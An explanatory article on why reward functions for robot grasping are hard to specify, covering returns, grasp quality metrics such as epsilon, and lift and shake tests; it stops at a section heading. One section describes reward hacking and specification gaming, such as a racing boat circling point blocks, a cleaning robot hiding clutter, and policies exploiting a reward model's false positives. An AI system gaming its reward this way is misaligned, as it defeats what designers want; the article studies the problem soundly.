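# Why rewards for physical robot tasks are hard to write, and how they are learned

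## What a reward function must do in a robot task

A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to what a robot did. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, this score defines the task. The robot tries something, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored higher. A robot can also use the reward function to plan, by predicting the scores of several courses of action before it moves and picking the one with the highest. In a board game, the score comes from the rules. When a robot handles objects, somebody has to decide what to score and how to measure it, and for many ordinary tasks both are hard.

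*Active Reward Learning*, by Daniel, Viering and colleagues, describes a grasping experiment in which a five-fingered hand on a robot arm must lift a cardboard box, hold it firmly enough that a nudge does not dislodge it, and keep it upright. The box measures 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres and contains two metal bars, weighing 350 grams together, so that the hand cannot succeed with a feeble grip or by crushing the cardboard. The hand has no camera image and no information about where its fingers touch the box. Software estimates the force at each fingertip from the joint torques and the geometry of the hand.

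### States, policies and returns

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. For the box, it would include the angle and speed of every joint, the position and tilt of the box, how the bars lie inside it, and the points of contact and the friction at each. The robot has only an observation, a partial description consisting here of joint angles and estimated fingertip forces. OpenAI's *Part 1* of an introduction to reinforcement learning warns that the field's notation often uses the symbol for a state where the robot has only an observation. In grasping, much of the trouble with rewards comes from the difference between the two.

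An action is whatever the robot gets to choose. It can be a motor command for a fraction of a second or something larger, such as one set of values for all 15 joints of the hand. A policy, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. Many policies are partly random, which lets the robot try grips it would otherwise miss.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the open hand to the box in the air or back on the table. As a sequence of states and actions it looks like this:

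τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

The same policy can produce different rollouts because the box may start slightly askew or a finger may land a little further along an edge. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The robot may not have a good model of the real physical dynamics.

The return R(τ) is the total reward over a rollout. Some versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that early reward counts for more. Since rollouts vary, what learning tries to make large is the expected return, the average over all the rollouts that a policy might produce:

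J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn by running π

The numbers assigned to outcomes can change which policy has the higher average. To judge their results, Daniel and colleagues graded grasps of the box −1 if the hand failed to lift it or would lose it under a small disturbance, 0 if the grip was firm but the box had lost its orientation, and 1 if the grip was firm and the box upright. Suppose policy A lifts the box perfectly in four attempts out of ten and drops it in the other six. Its expected return is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Policy B always grips the box firmly but tilts it, for an expected return of 0, so learning favours B. If the grades are changed to 0, 0.2 and 1, the expected returns become 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, and learning favours A, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. To specify a reward function, a designer must therefore choose the spacing between the grades as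 well as their order, because the spacing determines how much risk of a drop the robot should accept for a chance of an upright box.

### What the designer wants, what the robot measures, and the score

The person who sets the task wants the robot to hold a box upright without dropping it. The robot measures joint torques and angles, and training increases a number called the reward. The goal, the measurements and the reward are different things. The robot learns only from the reward, and the reward can depend only on what a person or device has measured.

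Daniel and colleagues write the link between them in a compact form:

R = R(o), where o = φ(τ)

Here φ is a procedure that reduces a whole rollout to a few quantities, the outcome features o, and the reward depends only on these features. For the box, they are the sizes of the fingertip forces. For other tasks, they might be the smallest distance to a goal or the total energy used.

Describing a rollout with a few features makes its reward easier to learn. If a robot records 30 signals a hundred times a second for ten seconds, one rollout is 30,000 numbers, and nobody could score enough rollouts to work out how reward depends on each of them. With five fingertip forces, a modest set of scored examples can reveal much of that relationship.

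However, the reward cannot depend on anything φ discards. If two rollouts have the same features, they get the same reward, whatever formula or learned function is applied to those features. If φ is the total force over all the fingers, for example, a hand can hold the box upright or tilted with the same total, so no reward based on that feature alone can favour the upright grip. Keeping the five forces separate may help, since a tilted box probably loads the fingers in a different pattern, but whether the pattern is distinct enough is an empirical question about this hand and this box. The choice of φ is therefore already part of the specification, because it determines which differences between rollouts can affect the reward. Daniel and colleagues set aside the problem of finding good features and assume that φ is known, and they remark that designers of reward functions usually do the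 same.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house for an owner who values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a plan that scores higher is never worse for the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner prefers the second plan by 2 to 1. Roughly, an omission does no harm as long as the omitted things together matter no more than any one of the things the reward includes. Omitting orientation fails that test for anyone who would rather have a slightly loose upright box than a firm one lying on its side.

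### A task whose reward is easy to write

Now take the box away and ask the robot only to bring its hand to a known point in space. Daniel and colleagues use such a task in simulation, with the reward

R = 1000 − 100 × (distance between hand and target)

and the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a standard simulated task for a seven-jointed arm, offers the plain negative distance in metres. A hand 20 centimetres away scores −0.20, and at 10 centimetres it scores −0.10.

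This is an analytic reward, an explicit formula over quantities that the robot or a simulator can measure. The arm's joint angles and link lengths determine where the hand is, and the target is given, so the distance between them is easy to calculate. The formula scores that distance, which is almost exactly what the designer wants to reduce. A small error lowers the reward only slightly, and the reward rises smoothly as the hand nears the target, so a learning algorithm can improve gradually. A planner can also calculate the reward for a position the arm has never visited, because the formula depends only on coordinates.

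### What the box adds

Most of the quantities that decide success with the box can't be seen. Whether it slips depends on friction, the exact points of contact and how the bars shift the weight. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) points out that a robot can determine many properties of objects reliably only by acting on them and watching what happens. A simulator can read such values from memory. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the physical world, the variables a reward formula needs are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

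Contact also spoils the smooth slope. Kroemer and colleagues describe manipulation as a series of regimes, within each of which motion changes continuously, with abrupt switches when a finger makes or breaks contact. A hand that misses a target point by three millimetres has almost succeeded. A fingertip that misses the edge of the box by three millimetres may leave it on the table. So even a designer who could measure finger positions perfectly would struggle to turn "nearly right" into a number. (Classical robotics has formulas that try to predict a grasp's quality from contact points and hand geometry; they need those contact points as input.)

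A firm grip and a precarious one can look and feel the same until something disturbs them. The grasp's grade depends on whether a small push would make the box drop, and if nobody pushes it, the recorded forces may not show this. The robot may have to shake or tug the box to find out what reward its grasp should get, just as the robot in an example from Kroemer and colleagues has to pull on a door to verify that it has locked it. Each reward query, meaning each request for the reward of one state or rollout, then requires a physical action, which takes time, whereas the reaching task needs only a subtraction and a square root.

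Finally, the designer wants several things at once. Kroemer and colleagues list a typical combination for a mug: pick it up, use little energy, and avoid hitting anything. They write the reward for a task as R = G − C, where G covers that task's goal and C is a cost common to a family of tasks. The formula doesn't specify how much energy a successful lift is worth. For the box, parts of the goal also conflict with each other. Squeezing harder makes the grip firmer up to a point, but it may also twist or crush the box. Any single number has to weigh firmness against orientation, and most people who can recognize a good grasp could not say what weights they use.

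### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward comes only on success or at the end of a rollout, while a dense reward comes at every step and gives some information about progress. The Farama Foundation's reaching task has both versions. The dense reward is the negative distance from the hand to the target. The sparse reward is −1 on every step when the hand is 5 centimetres or more from the target and 0 when it is closer. An attempt lasts 50 steps, so a hand that arrives after 20 steps and stays there collects −20, and one that never arrives collects −50, whether it came close or moved the wrong way throughout.

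A sparse reward is appealing because it can stay close to what the designer wants. "The box is up, firm and upright" leaves little room for dispute, provided that someone can check it. But a sparse reward gives the learner little information. Zhang and colleagues note that a success signal at the end does not show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier progress. This is tolerable for reaching, since a hand moving at random will occasionally enter a 5-centimetre zone. But fifteen finger joints moving at random will almost never lift a heavy box, and until one attempt succeeds, every attempt gets the same score.

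Dense rewards for such tasks are usually meant to measure progress. *RoboReward* (2026) distinguishes between a binary reward (1 for success, 0 otherwise), a continuous progress score between 0 and 1, and a coarser progress score with five levels. In a simulator the software can supply the progress value, but on a real table someone has to define it. This is hard because progress depends on what has already happened as well as on the current image. If the robot has to lift the box and put it back in the same place, the first and last images look alike, even though the robot has finished the task by the last one.

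Dense rewards can also backfire, because the reward for an intermediate step can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated racing boat that earned points for hitting blocks along the course and circled through the same blocks without finishing the race. With the box, a designer might reward the robot for every time step on which all five fingers touch the cardboard. Lifting the box could break that contact, so the highest-scoring policy could well be to hold it tight and leave it on the table.

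### Reward models, false positives and reward hacking

When no formula is available and a human cannot watch every attempt, one option is a reward model, a function fitted to data to predict the reward. The data may be ratings of past attempts, pictures of finished tasks or scored videos. A success classifier is a reward model that outputs the probability that the task is done. Someone must set a threshold to judge attempts with it. *Robometer* (2026), for example, ends an attempt and counts it as a success once the predicted probability exceeds 0.6.

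Every reward model will produce some false positives, which are failed rollouts that it scores as successes, such as one that leaves a box tilted instead of upright.

Reward hacking is gaining a high score from the specified reward without doing what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is meant to put everything where it belongs but is rewarded for minimising visible clutter. The robot can score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing the reward used in training with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if the training reward ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. The house-cleaning reward that covers only the attic is hackable in this sense. If every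 policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A particular learner may never find the bad policy, but Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can find an exploit that a poorer one would have missed.

A robot can exploit errors in both hand-written and learned rewards. With a learned reward, the errors it exploits are false positives. Suppose a reward model for the box mistakes a tilted grip for an upright one in one attempt out of fifty. A person who checks a random sample of attempts may think that good enough. But if the misjudged grips share a feature, such as a thumb pressed flat against one corner, and are easier for the robot than a proper grasp, training will make them more frequent. The error rate measured before training will then be a poor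 guide to the error rate on the trained policy's attempts.

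## Formulas for grasp quality and how well they predict real grasps

If a formula could predict from the positions of the fingers whether the box will stay in the hand, the robot would not have to shake the box to find out. Robotics surveys list as many as 24 formulas meant to do this, called grasp quality metrics. The most widely used is epsilon, from *Planning Optimal Grasps* (Ferrari and Canny, 1992). It has a clear physical meaning, so it is a good test of how well an analytic reward for grasping can work.

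### Contacts, friction and force closure

A fingertip can push on an object but cannot pull it. The push has a part perpendicular to the surface, called the normal force, and a part along the surface, which friction supplies. The part along the surface can be at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This coefficient depends on both materials and is typically about 0.7 for rubber on plastic. The forces within this limit form a cone around the surface normal, called the friction cone. Its sides are 27 degrees from the normal when μ is 0.5 and 14 degrees when μ is 0.25. A finger slips if it has to push at a larger angle from the normal.

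A force that does not point through the object's centre of mass also turns the object. A wrench combines the force and torque in one vector. It has six numbers for a solid object (three for force and three for torque) and three for a flat object that moves only in its own plane.

A grasp has force closure if the fingers can balance any outside force and torque while the contact force at each finger stays within its friction cone. Force closure is a yes-or-no property that sets no limit on how hard the fingers press, so it does not distinguish a grasp that resists a nudge with a light squeeze from one that would have to crush the object to do so.

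Ferrari and Canny turned force closure into a number by limiting the fingers to a total normal force of 1 and considering all the wrenches they can then exert on the object. In practice, software replaces each friction cone with a pyramid, computes the wrench produced by a force along each edge, and takes the smallest convex shape that contains these wrenches. If the grasp has force closure, the origin lies inside this shape. The distance from the origin to the surface in a given direction is the size of the largest disturbance in the opposite direction that the fingers can cancel. Epsilon is the shortest of these distances, or equivalently the radius of the largest ball centered at the origin that fits inside the shape. Ferrari and Canny took the minimum because a robot usually can't control where the next disturbance comes from.

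### A disc between two fingers

Take a flat disc of radius 1, with one finger at its leftmost point and one at its rightmost, each pointing at the centre. With a normal force of 1, the edges of the two friction cones give these wrenches, written as (horizontal force, vertical force, torque):

left finger: (1, μ, −μ) and (1, −μ, μ)

right finger: (−1, μ, μ) and (−1, −μ, −μ)

The four points are the corners of a tetrahedron around the origin. One of its faces contains both of the right finger's points and the first of the left finger's. On that face, −μ × (horizontal force) + (vertical force) − (torque) = μ, and the usual formula for the distance from a point to a plane gives

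ε = μ / √(μ² + 2)

The other three faces are equally far away, so this distance is the grasp's epsilon. It is 0.33 for μ = 0.5 and 0.17 for μ = 0.25.

The weakest direction is close to a vertical push at one fingertip. The other finger can't help much, because a vertical force from it would spin the disc. The two fingers must press equally hard to keep the disc from moving sideways, so the finger resisting the push gets only half the total normal force and can supply at most μ/2 of friction.

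Even in this simple case, geometry alone does not determine the score, which nearly halves between the two values of μ although the fingers are in the same places. The robot does not have an exact value for μ. Published tables give a range for each pair of materials, and a camera image of the disc may not show that it is dusty or greasy.

Epsilon also depends on conventions. Ferrari and Canny's second version of the metric lets each finger press with a force of 1 independently of the other, and under it the disc at μ = 0.5 scores 0.58 instead of 0.33. The two versions can also rank two grasps differently. Forces and torques have different units, so combining them requires a conversion factor. Roa and Suárez (2014), in *Grasp quality measures*, mention dividing torque by a length taken from the object, such as the largest distance from its centre of mass to its surface. Without such a correction,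 a disc with a radius of 5 centimetres, measured in newtons and metres, scores 0.025. Epsilon can therefore rank grasps computed under one convention, but no particular value means that a grasp will hold. This is a drawback in a reward, because the spacing between scores affects how much risk a robot learns to take.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Two fingers have force closure only if the straight line between their contacts lies inside both friction cones. If the right finger lands δ degrees round the rim from the ideal point, this line tilts by δ/2 relative to each normal. The robot must therefore place its fingers more accurately when there is less friction. The grasp tolerates an error of 53 degrees at μ = 0.5, 28 degrees at μ = 0.25, and only 14 degrees at μ = 0.12, which is 1.2 centimetres on the 5-centimetre disc.

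Placing a grasp accurately requires knowing where the object is. *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) compares two programs that estimate an object's position and orientation from images. Grasps planned with the better program had an estimated success rate of 89.9 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for the other. Success fell steadily as the error in three-dimensional position grew.

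The calculation also needs the object's centre of mass, because torque is measured around it. Roa and Suárez point out that a real object's density is usually unknown, and its full shape may be too. The centre of mass can also shift during the lift, as with the box containing two loose metal bars.

These formulas also assume that the object is rigid. *Human Universal Grasping* (2026) illustrates the problem with a different metric, the depth to which the hand penetrates a model of the object. When a person correctly grasps a pillow, the fingers sink in, so a rigid model of the pillow counts almost the whole grasp as penetration. The metric can also make the opposite error, because an object that only touches the back of the palm gets a good penetration score but will fall.

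Epsilon describes a finished grasp, and perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the object stays still while the fingers close. On a real robot, one finger usually touches first and pushes the object towards the others or away from them. Kim, Iwamoto and colleagues argue in *Physically-based Grasp Quality Evaluation under Pose Uncertainty* (2013) that a real hand can seldom reproduce the planned final grasp, so a score for the planned contacts is of limited use.

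A robot with touch sensors could close its hand first and compute epsilon from the actual contacts. Lechuz-Sierra, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian optimization for robust robotic grasping using a sensorized compliant hand*, did this with a soft three-fingered hand. They found that sensor noise and uncertainty about the positions of the flexible fingers made metrics based on contact points less reliable. The score is also sparse, because grasps without force closure usually score zero, so they added small bonuses for coming near the object and for each fingertip in contact. In simulated grasps of a mustard bottle, the average epsilon score (scaled to run from 0 to 1) then rose from 0.32 to 0.66.

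### Twelve metrics and 5,220 shakes

These objections don't show how badly the formulas perform, because a metric could rest on false assumptions and still rank grasps well. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Grasp Metrics*, Goins, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) tested this on a real arm with a three-fingered hand.

Goins and colleagues had 22 people pose a virtual copy of the hand around nine everyday objects until they were satisfied with the grasp. This produced 522 grasps, and software computed twelve common metrics for each. The real robot then performed each grasp ten times, for a total of 5,220 trials. In each trial, it lifted the object and swung each of its three wrist joints in turn to the limit and back. A trial failed if the object fell, or slipped and hit the table. The researchers called a grasp good if it succeeded in at least eight of its ten trials, which made 376 grasps good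 and 146 bad.

They summarised each metric by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good grasp gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect metric gives 1. The last column below shows how many of the good grasps each metric accepts when its threshold accepts a tenth of the bad ones.

| Metric | AUC | Good grasps accepted |
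|---|---|---|
| Grasp energy (distance from points on the hand to the object) | 0.79 | 43% |
| Finger extension | 0.65 | 24% |
| Skewness (alignment of the hand with the object's main axis) | 0.65 | 21% |
| Share of the object's volume inside the hand | 0.65 | 24% |
| Distance of contacts from the centre of mass, along the main axis | 0.62 | 14% |
| Total flexion of the fingers | 0.61 | 12% |
| Evenness of the triangle between the fingertips | 0.57 | 13% |
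| Distance of contacts from the centre of mass, across the main axis | 0.56 | 15% |
| Finger spread | 0.56 | 13% |
| Epsilon | 0.53 | 12% |
| Volume of the set of wrenches | 0.52 | 2% |
| Size of the triangle between the fingertips | 0.51 | 5% |
| Learned combination of the top nine | 0.81 | 50% |

Epsilon and the volume of the wrench set, the two metrics based on the physics of forces and torques, predicted real grasps barely better than chance. The best single metric, grasp energy, roughly measures how closely the hand wraps around the object and doesn't involve forces.

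Goins and colleagues attribute this result to people's preference for wrapping the fingers around an object, often without the palm touching it. By the calculation, many of these grasps lacked force closure and had an epsilon of zero, but they held very well on the real robot because the fingers enclosed the object. Goins and colleagues add that epsilon might prove useful with other objects and grasps, which seems right. Their sample came from people who thought each grasp would work, so it probably contained few of the hopeless grasps that are easy to reject using epsilon. The figure of 0.53 means that epsilon can't be used to separate good grasps from bad ones among plausible candidates, which is the distinction a reward has to make for a robot that has already learned the basics.

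The learned combination is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible function to examples and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its overall AUC is hardly better than that of grasp energy, but it does better when few false positives are allowed. When each method's threshold is set to accept 5 percent of bad grasps, the Gaussian process accepts 38 percent of good ones and grasp energy accepts 23 percent. The training and test grasps came from the same nine objects, so the result does not show how well the Gaussian process would work on new objects.

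Even these error rates would be a problem in a reward. In this sample 72 percent of grasps were good, but a robot early in training might produce only 5 good grasps in a hundred. If the error rates stayed the same, a classifier that accepts half of the good grasps and a tenth of the bad ones would pass 2 or 3 good grasps and 9 or 10 bad ones, so about four in five of the grasps it rewarded would be failures.

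### More than 1,700 grasps on two robots

Goins and colleagues computed their metrics from the simulated grasp and carefully reproduced it. To test the formulas more fairly, Rubert, Kappler and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Grasp Success in the Real World*, recomputed the metrics from the real grasp. They printed exact physical copies of the virtual objects, tracked them by camera, and used the positions of the hand and object after the fingers had closed. The robot then lifted the object and held it for three seconds. They collected more than 1,700 valid grasps on two robots with different three-fingered hands.

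They used seven metrics. They left out epsilon because in earlier work it had correlated strongly with the volume of the wrench set, which they kept. On the first robot's grasps, that volume alone predicted success or failure with 58 to 64 percent accuracy, depending on the test. The best single metric, which measures how close the finger joints are to the middle of their range and includes nothing about the object, reached 69 to 72 percent.

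Combining the metrics raised accuracy to about 80 percent, but only when the test included repetitions of planned grasps from the training data. On new planned grasps, accuracy was about 70 percent. The headline figure of 85 percent comes from the second robot, where each planned grasp had one of three labels: robust if every repetition held, fragile if the results were mixed, and futile if none held. All repetitions of a grasp share its label, so a classifier that recognises a grasp from training can copy the label. For new grasps, accuracy was 75 to 81 percent.

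The label counts are more informative than the accuracy. Of 616 grasps on the second robot, 319 were fragile, meaning that the same planned grasp of the same object sometimes held and sometimes did not. Any score computed from the plan alone must be the same for both outcomes.

All these accuracies exclude attempts that went wrong before there was a grasp to judge. On the first robot, Rubert and colleagues discarded 243 of 1,349 attempts, for instance because the hand knocked the object away or toppled it while closing. A robot working on its own would have to count most of those as failures.

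The same study tested two other substitutes for a real trial. A physics simulation of the fingers closing on the object correctly predicted the real outcome in 64 percent of cases, and people who saw pictures of the grasp did so in 61 percent. The people predicted success for 35 of the 36 grasps that failed. They agreed with the simulation in 85 percent of cases, which had earlier looked like evidence that the simulation was realistic, but both lacked the same information. The simulation had no gravity and no table, and the pictures did not show which way was down.

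### Averaging over what the robot does not know

Epsilon's errors may come from wrong inputs rather than faulty physics. If so, it should help to compute epsilon for many possible inputs and prefer grasps that score well on most of them.

Weisz and Allen (2012) provide the best evidence for this in *Pose Error Robust Grasping from Contact Wrench Space Metrics*. They moved a simulated object by up to 10 millimetres in each direction on the table and turned it by up to 20 degrees either way, closed the hand each time, and counted how often the grasp had force closure. For 72 of 96 tools, the grasp with the highest epsilon was not the one that kept force closure most often.

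They then tried ten objects on a real robot, with random position errors from the same range. Grasps chosen for their probability of force closure succeeded in 85 of 93 trials, and grasps chosen for their epsilon in 63 of 93. Nearly all of the difference came from five larger objects that the hand could not enclose, on which the first method succeeded in 35 of 43 trials and the second in 16. On small, roughly cylindrical objects both methods almost always worked. The errors in the experiment matched those in the simulation, which favours the averaged metric, but the comparison still shows that force closure is worth computing when it is averaged over many possible sets of contacts. Averaging made the metric slow to compute, however, as each grasp took 18,081 simulations and up to two hours on a processor of the time.

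Kim and colleagues also predicted real success rates significantly better by simulating how the object moves during the grasp and varying its starting position. A simulation can therefore predict real grasps better than the one Rubert and colleagues tested, if it includes factors like these.

The same idea works when the object's shape is unknown. *UNCLE-Grasp* (2026) applies it to strawberries partly hidden by leaves. Software generates many possible full shapes for the berry, computes epsilon for each, and scores the grasp by the average epsilon minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the multiple is 1, a grasp with an epsilon of 0.10 for every shape scores 0.10, while one with 0.30 for half the shapes and 0 for the rest scores 0, despite its higher average of 0.15.

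When friction is unknown, *FIRMGrasp* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) computes epsilon at a pessimistic μ, the average of the worst tenth of the values considered possible. In the paper's harsher scenario, where half of all surfaces are slippery, this μ is about 0.12. Of 1,599 simulated grasps that had force closure at μ = 0.7, 53 percent lost it at the pessimistic μ. Round objects lost few grasps (5 percent for a sphere), while a mustard bottle lost 86 percent.

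They also executed 641 grasps with certified force closure in a physics simulator, and only 302 got hold of the object. Of those, 279 survived shaking at the friction the planner had assumed. Most failures therefore happened before the object was held, and epsilon only describes a grasp after that point.

When Enwerem and colleagues shook the 302 grasps at lower friction, ordinary epsilon had an AUC of 0.53, the same as in Goins and colleagues' real-robot test of nine objects twelve years earlier. The pessimistic version reached 0.63. A version that used the actual friction of each trial reached only 0.64, so not knowing μ explains only part of epsilon's poor performance on this test. In a gentler test, a lift followed by a sideways pull, ordinary epsilon scored 0.67 and the pessimistic version 0.78, though on only 51 grasps. Enwerem and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical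 hand.

### Training a planner on metric scores

The strongest practical evidence for the formulas comes from *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), a dataset and grasp planner for a two-fingered gripper. The dataset contains 6.7 million synthetic depth images generated from thousands of object models, each paired with a grasp and its score from an analytic metric. A neural network trained only on these examples, with no real grasps, learned to predict from a depth image whether a grasp would succeed. On a real robot, the planner succeeded in 93 percent of attempts on eight known objects with deliberately difficult shapes. On 40 new household objects, 68 of the 69 grasps it classified as robust succeeded.

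The gap between this result and the AUC of 0.53 can be explained by what each system had to do. Two opposing fingers are close to the disc example, where the wrench calculation is most believable. A planner also chooses among many candidates, so only its top choices need to be right. The figure of 68 out of 69 measures how often those choices succeed, and a planner can reach it while rejecting many grasps that would have held. A reward function has to grade every grasp the policy produces, including mediocre ones, and training then favours the grasps that the reward function overrates.

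### A learned score that moves with epsilon

Alexiev, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a different kind of evidence for epsilon in *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*. They trained a five-fingered hand to grasp without a camera or touch sensors, using only its joint angles and its own previous commands. Besides moving the fingers, the policy outputs a grasp score between 0 and 1, and the arm starts to lift when this score is high enough. Training didn't include labels for which grasps were stable. The policy was rewarded for contact, for height and for holding the object near a goal, so a score that triggered the lift too early or too late reduced its reward.

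The hand grasped 96 percent of a standard set of simulated household objects when it used the score, and 73 percent when a fixed five-second timer replaced the score. Within a single attempt, the rank correlation between the score and epsilon averaged 0.77 (0.78 in successful attempts and 0.61 in failed ones). Alexiev and colleagues computed epsilon from the simulator's record of the true contacts and never used it in the reward.

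So a policy that had to learn when a grasp was ready learned something similar to the 1992 formula. This supports the view that epsilon measures something real when its inputs are correct. But a correlation within one attempt is easier to achieve than agreement on how to rank finished grasps. Both numbers presumably rise as the fingers close and fall when the object slips away, so they could correlate without agreeing on which of two firm-looking grasps would survive a shake. The epsilon in this comparison was also computed from exact contact points, which are available in a simulator but can't be read from the physical hand, because its only sensors are joint encoders.

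## Testing a grasp by moving the object

A robot that can't measure the quantities a grasp formula needs can still test whether a grasp holds by moving the object. Goins and colleagues judged the formulas against a test of this kind, a lift followed by a swing of the wrist joints. The robot disturbs the object, a sensor records what happens, and a rule converts the reading into a number. This requires no estimate of friction or model of the object, because the test uses the actual object and friction. But the sensor reading can be wrong, and the result holds only for the disturbance the designer chose.

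### Lifting the object and checking that it is still there

The simplest test is to raise the hand, wait, and check whether the object came with it. *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) required a lift of 30 centimetres, while *DA-GRD* (2026), a method that uses touch to recover from bad grasps, requires 5.

It is hard to see whether a grasp succeeded because the hand often hides the object. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, checked grasps without looking at the hand. Seven robots made about 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from bins. After an attempt, the robot moved its arm out of the camera's view and photographed the bin, then opened the gripper over the bin and took a second photograph. The two pictures should match if the gripper had been empty, but a dropped object would change some pixels, so the software recorded a success when the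 difference exceeded a threshold.

Moving a small object changes few pixels, so this test can miss a successful grasp. Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed their best policy's failures and found that 3 of 28 apparent misgrasps were really successes. Correcting these raises the success rate over 714 attempts only from 96.1 to 96.5 percent. The same error could matter more in a reward, because it occurs mainly with small objects and so slightly lowers the average reward for picking them up, though the policy learned very well despite it. They checked only apparent failures, so the review doesn't measure the rate of false positives.

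The timing of the check also affects the result. The robot sometimes lifted a soft toy octopus by one tentacle and ended the attempt, but the toy slipped out as the arm rose further. The software recorded a failure, though a slightly earlier check would have recorded a success.

In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026) measured the object's height directly. Their four-fingered hand rose 10 centimetres and held still for 3 seconds. An image-segmentation program then located the object, and a depth camera showed whether it was at least 5 centimetres higher than before. When the program couldn't find the object, a second model inferred the outcome from how far the fingers had stopped short of their commanded positions. The researchers checked all 10,000 results by eye and found 351 missed successes and 415 false positives. The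 false positives made up about 9 percent of the grasps that the software had labelled successful.

A later detector that combined joint angles, touch, sound and video agreed with the human check in 99.1 percent of cases, and a version that used only joint angles agreed in 97.8 percent. At least for this hand, the finger positions after the lift showed more reliably than the external camera whether it was holding something.

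### Shaking it

Plenty of grasps that survive a slow lift are loose. Hogan, Bauza and colleagues (2018), in *Tactile Regrasp*, therefore had a two-fingered gripper squeeze each object with a constant 30 newtons, lift it and shake it for 4 seconds. They scored the grasp by how long it lasted:

- 0 if the object fell before the shaking started
- 0.5 × (seconds of shaking survived) / 4 if it fell during the shaking
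- 1 if it was still in the gripper at the end

An object that falls after 3 seconds scores 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. One that falls after 3.9 seconds scores 0.49, and one that lasts the full 4 seconds scores 1. Hogan and colleagues chose the jump at 4 seconds to separate failures clearly from successes. As with the grades for the cardboard box, the spacing affects how much risk a robot would learn to take. A grip that always fails after 3 seconds averages 0.375. A grip that holds four times in ten, and drops the object before the shaking starts the other six, averages 0.4, so the robot would learn to prefer it. That seems right for a robot that has to carry things, but less obviously so for one that only has to pass an object to someone beside it.

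The designer of the test also chooses how long the shaking lasts. *Bayesian Grasp* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared its own score with a version of Hogan's in which the shaking lasted up to 300 seconds. An object that falls after 10 seconds scores 1 on Hogan's original scale and 0.03 on the 300-second scale.

Xue and colleagues' score also accounts for slipping. A strip of five pressure sensors on the gripper takes a reading before the test and after each of four fast movements. A large change at one point means the object has fallen, and opposite changes at neighbouring points mean it has slid along the finger. Objects that fall score at most 0.5. The rest score 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−x/1000), where x is the total size of the slip signal, so an object that slides along the fingers without falling gets less than the 1 it would get under Hogan's score.

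### Searching for the disturbance that breaks the grasp

A fixed shake may push in a direction that the grasp resists well, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second neural network, the adversary, to pick the disturbance. It received an image of the grasped part of the object and predicted how likely each action was to dislodge the object. In the shaking version, it had 15 actions (five hand orientations, with three shaking directions for each), all at 2 shakes a second and an amplitude of 25 millimetres. In the snatching version, the robot's other arm took hold of the object and pulled, with a choice of 36 places and angles.

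The grasping network then learned from these labels:

- 0 if the grasp failed
- 1 − α × (the adversary's highest predicted chance of dislodging the object) if the grasp succeeded

The weight α sets how much the adversary affects the label. With α = 1, a grasp gets a label of 0.3 if it lifts the object but has a predicted 70 percent chance of losing it under the worst shake.

During training the gripper squeezed with only 7 of its possible 35 newtons, so that the adversary had a chance of dislodging the object. The shaking dislodged it in about 500 of about 2,400 grasps that had picked it up, and the snatching did so in about 200 of 700, though a lift test would have counted all of these grasps as good.

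For the final comparison, Pinto and colleagues went back to lifting. Each policy had ten tries at each of ten new objects.

| Training | Weak grip | Full grip with rubber fingertips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasp attempts only (56,000) | 47% | 68% |
| With shaking adversary | 58% | 80% |
| With shaking, then snatching adversary | 65% | 82% |

The increase from 47 to 65 percent is too large to be luck, but the one from 80 to 82 percent is two attempts in a hundred and could easily be chance. The gains were also uneven. At full grip, success with a hand tool fell from ten out of ten to six out of ten after adversarial training.

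In *ARMFUL*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in simulation, with a robot that wraps its whole arm around large objects such as chairs. They built two training sets of equal size. One contained arm positions that had lifted the object, and the other contained only positions that had also held it through shaking and a 30-newton push, even with the joint angles slightly off. The model trained on the second set lifted unfamiliar objects 2.5 percentage points more often and familiar ones 3.9 points more often. So a tougher test can produce better training data even when lifting is the only goal, although the gain here was small.

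### Measuring how much force a grasp resists

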